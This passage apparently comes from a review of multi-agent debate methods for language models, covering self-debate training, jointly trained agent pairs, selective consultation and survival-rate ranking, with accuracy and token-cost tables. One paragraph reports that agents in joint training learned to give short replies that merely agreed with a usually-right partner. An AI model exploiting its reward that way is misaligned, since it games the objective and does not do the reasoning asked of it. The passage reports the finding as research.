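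One of the paper's examples suggests that confidence isn't always what changes an agent's mind. Five agents had to name the phase of the Moon when it sets at noon. Two said full moon (confidence 3 each), two said waning crescent (2 and 3), and one gave the right answer, third quarter (2). Full moon had the highest total confidence, with 6 to waning crescent's 5 and third quarter's 2. Yet one of the agents that had said full moon switched to third quarter, citing its peer's stronger reasoning, and raised its confidence to 8.

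### Training a model to criticise its own answers

*Learning from Self-Debate* builds on this ability to assess an argument. In its extension of the urn model, where an agent's private critique also adds to the counts, the expected change in belief is

(critique's expected count for the right answer − critique's total count × current belief) / new total count

Suppose the agent with counts (3, 2) reads five answers, and its critique adds 2 more counts, of which 1.5 go to the right answer. An uninformative critique would have given that answer 1.2. The difference of 0.3, divided by the new total of 12, raises the agent's expected belief from 60% to 62.5%. If the critique keeps the same advantage, the next two rounds add only 1.6 and 1.2 percentage points, because the total grows by 7 each time. The agents' answers also become more alike, so the final vote corrects fewer errors. Accuracy should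 therefore rise early in a debate and may then fall, as it did on three of the paper's four mathematics benchmarks.

The training is meant to make the critique more accurate. For each mathematics problem, the model writes eight solutions. The program keeps problems with both right and wrong solutions, shows the model two of its own solutions and asks for a final answer. In the more successful version, one solution gives the most common answer and the other gives the second most common, in random order so that the model can't learn to prefer a position. The model earns a reward for getting the right answer, both at first and after reading the pair. The outside information again comes from the answer key, which is used only during training.

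This paper, unlike most in this area, lets us compare debate and voting with the same trained model. The table gives average accuracy (%) on four competition mathematics benchmarks. The larger vote uses 32 answers on three of the benchmarks and 4 answers on the other.

| Model after self-debate training | Vote of five | Five agents, one exchange | Larger vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.1 | 35.8 | 37.4 |
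| Qwen3-4B | 54.2 | 57.7 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.7 | 61.6 | 65.0 |

Debate was more accurate than a vote on the same five initial answers for all three models, and the margin was wider for the larger ones. The baseline, a model trained on the same kind of problems without self-debate, never gained as much as one point from debating. This is good evidence that training can remove the neutrality that Choi and colleagues describe.

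The larger vote still did better than debate. It was more accurate in eight of the nine comparisons on the three benchmarks with 32 votes, and about level with debate on the benchmark with only four. One exchange among five agents uses as much compute as 20 to 30 independent answers under the formula in *PACE*, depending on how much of each call the response takes up, so 32 votes use only slightly more. Anyone who wants the most accurate answer from these models might therefore train them with self-debate and then have them vote.

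### Training two agents together

Qiao and colleagues train both members of a pair while they debate. An agent earns a reward for a right answer, plus a bonus equal to a quarter of the improvement in its partner's accuracy in the next round. The bonus is meant to encourage useful influence, since an agent earns nothing for persuading its partner of an error. To encourage stable answers, the training also gives less weight to responses that the model assigned low probabilities as it wrote them.

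The effect was largest for Qwen2.5-3B when it debated Qwen3-4B, a stronger model. The table shows each method's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after five rounds of debate.

| Training | Weaker agent |
|---|---|
| None | 54.8% |
| Influence bonus only | 53.5% |
| Stability only | 55.9% |
| Joint training with neither | 60.2% |
| Each agent trained alone | 60.2% |
| Joint training with both | 66.5% |

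Oddly, either half of the method alone does worse than joint training with neither half, while the two together do much better. The paper's margins of error cover repeated tests of the trained models but not repeated training, so some of this pattern may be due to chance in the training runs.

Training did not improve the weaker agent's first answers, which were right 38.8% of the time before training and 37.6% after. Its whole gain came after it began reading its partner's solutions. Its final accuracy was also well above the 54.1% that the trained stronger agent scored on its first answers, so it did more than copy those answers. But the stronger agent also improved, to 65.8%, over the same five rounds. Without a comparison to agents that reconsider alone, we can't tell how much of either gain came from having more attempts.

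The method added little when two copies of Qwen2.5-3B debated each other. One copy's final accuracy was 39.8% without training, 41.6% with ordinary joint training and 42.0% with the full method. At test time, outside information comes from the stronger partner, and a copy of the same model can't provide it.

Qiao and colleagues don't compare their debates with voting, because the debates have no final vote. Their fairest comparison is with the pair of agents trained separately, for many more passes through the problems. The stronger agent in that pair reached 67.8%, slightly above either agent trained with the full method. If a user can take the stronger agent's answer, the case for training the two together is weak.

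When joint training used neither the bonus nor the stability term, agents sometimes learned to give short replies that merely agreed with their partner. If an agent earns its reward only for the final answer, copying a partner who is usually right is a good strategy, so training can reintroduce the herding it was supposed to remove.

### Choosing whom to hear

The remaining methods save computation by selecting which agents communicate. In the leader–supporter design of Yoa and colleagues, the leader reads its peers' responses only when it is uncertain, as measured by the probabilities of the words in its final answer. It reads a critic's response first, then if necessary a supporter's, and finally an expert's, revising its answer along the way. The process uses about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single agent.

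Their theorem puts the improvement over the leader alone at no less than

P(leader is uncertain) × P(a consulted peer reasons correctly) × gain from reading such a peer

where the second probability covers only the uncertain cases. If the leader is uncertain on 30% of questions, a peer reasons correctly on half of those, and reading it raises accuracy by 20 points, the total gain is at least three points. The theorem assumes, however, that when no consulted peer reasons correctly, the leader does no worse on average than if it had kept its own answer. That rules out much of the harm that Wynn and colleagues observed, where agents abandoned right answers after reading wrong ones.

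The design also depends on the leader being uncertain when it is wrong. *SVR-MAD* (Jiang, Shahout and colleagues, 2026) had six copies of GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V3.1 answer each olympiad mathematics question, then ranked the copies by confidence, using either word probabilities or the confidence they stated. When at least four of the six were right, the top-ranked copy was right 67% to 87% of the time, but a random pick would have been right at least 67% of the time. When only one was right, the top-ranked copy was right 5% to 34% of the time, compared with 17% for a random pick. The rankings therefore did little better than chance at choosing between copies.

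Jiang and colleagues rank agents by how well their answers survive challenges instead. An agent reads one dissenting peer at a time, and its survival rate is

(times it kept its answer − times it changed it) / number of challenges

When only one of the six agents was right, the agent with the highest survival rate was the right one 47% to 49% of the time. When two were right, the agent with the highest survival rate was one of them 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 33% for a random pick. Similarly, an ideal reasoner's refusal to switch shows that it has strong evidence. Choosing agents by survival rate works only if wrong agents switch answers more readily than right ones, so it would fail for a model that never switches.

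The paper calls its method Bayesian-inspired, but it resembles Bayes' rule only loosely. Once an agent has been challenged, its survival rate replaces its initial score instead of combining with it. An agent that has survived its only challenge gets the same score as one that has survived ten out of ten.

In the full method, the agent with the highest score faces its strongest opponents, and the program accepts that agent's answer once its score passes a threshold. If no score passes the threshold before the budget runs out, the agents vote. The table compares this method with a vote on the six initial answers. HLE is a set of expert-level questions, limited here to non-mathematical multiple-choice questions.

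| Model and benchmark | Vote of six | SVR-MAD | Tokens relative to the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, olympiad mathematics | 36.7% | 42.8% | 1.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HLE | 13.9% | 21.4% | 2.8 times |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, olympiad mathematics | 31.8% | 41.5% | 4.5 times |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, HLE | 14.1% | 16.7% | 3.1 times |

None of the models gets extra training, so they are on equal terms, but the same number of tokens would have been enough for votes of about 11 to 27 answers. Jiang and colleagues also left out questions on which all six agents agreed at first, so the gains over a whole benchmark would be smaller. A larger vote might still have been less accurate than debate, because most of these questions are ones the models usually get wrong, and more votes tend to confirm a mistaken majority. SVR-MAD was at most 1.4 points better than the most accurate rival form of debate in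 each test, but it used 38% to 61% fewer tokens.

Outside information can also come from asking the same model a different question. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, had five agents estimate the probabilities of 49 diseases from a patient's record. Separately, they had a model estimate how likely each disease was given the patient's background and how likely the symptoms were under each disease, then combined the two estimates with Bayes' rule. They gave more weight to agents whose estimates were closer to this result.

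The backward estimate was often less accurate than the agents it was used to judge. But it worked better as a reference than the agents' average or an additional agent's estimate, presumably because its errors were less like the agents' errors. The agents in this experiment answered only once and did not debate. The method also requires a fixed list of answers, as well as evidence that researchers can divide into background and symptoms, which a typical debate question doesn't provide.
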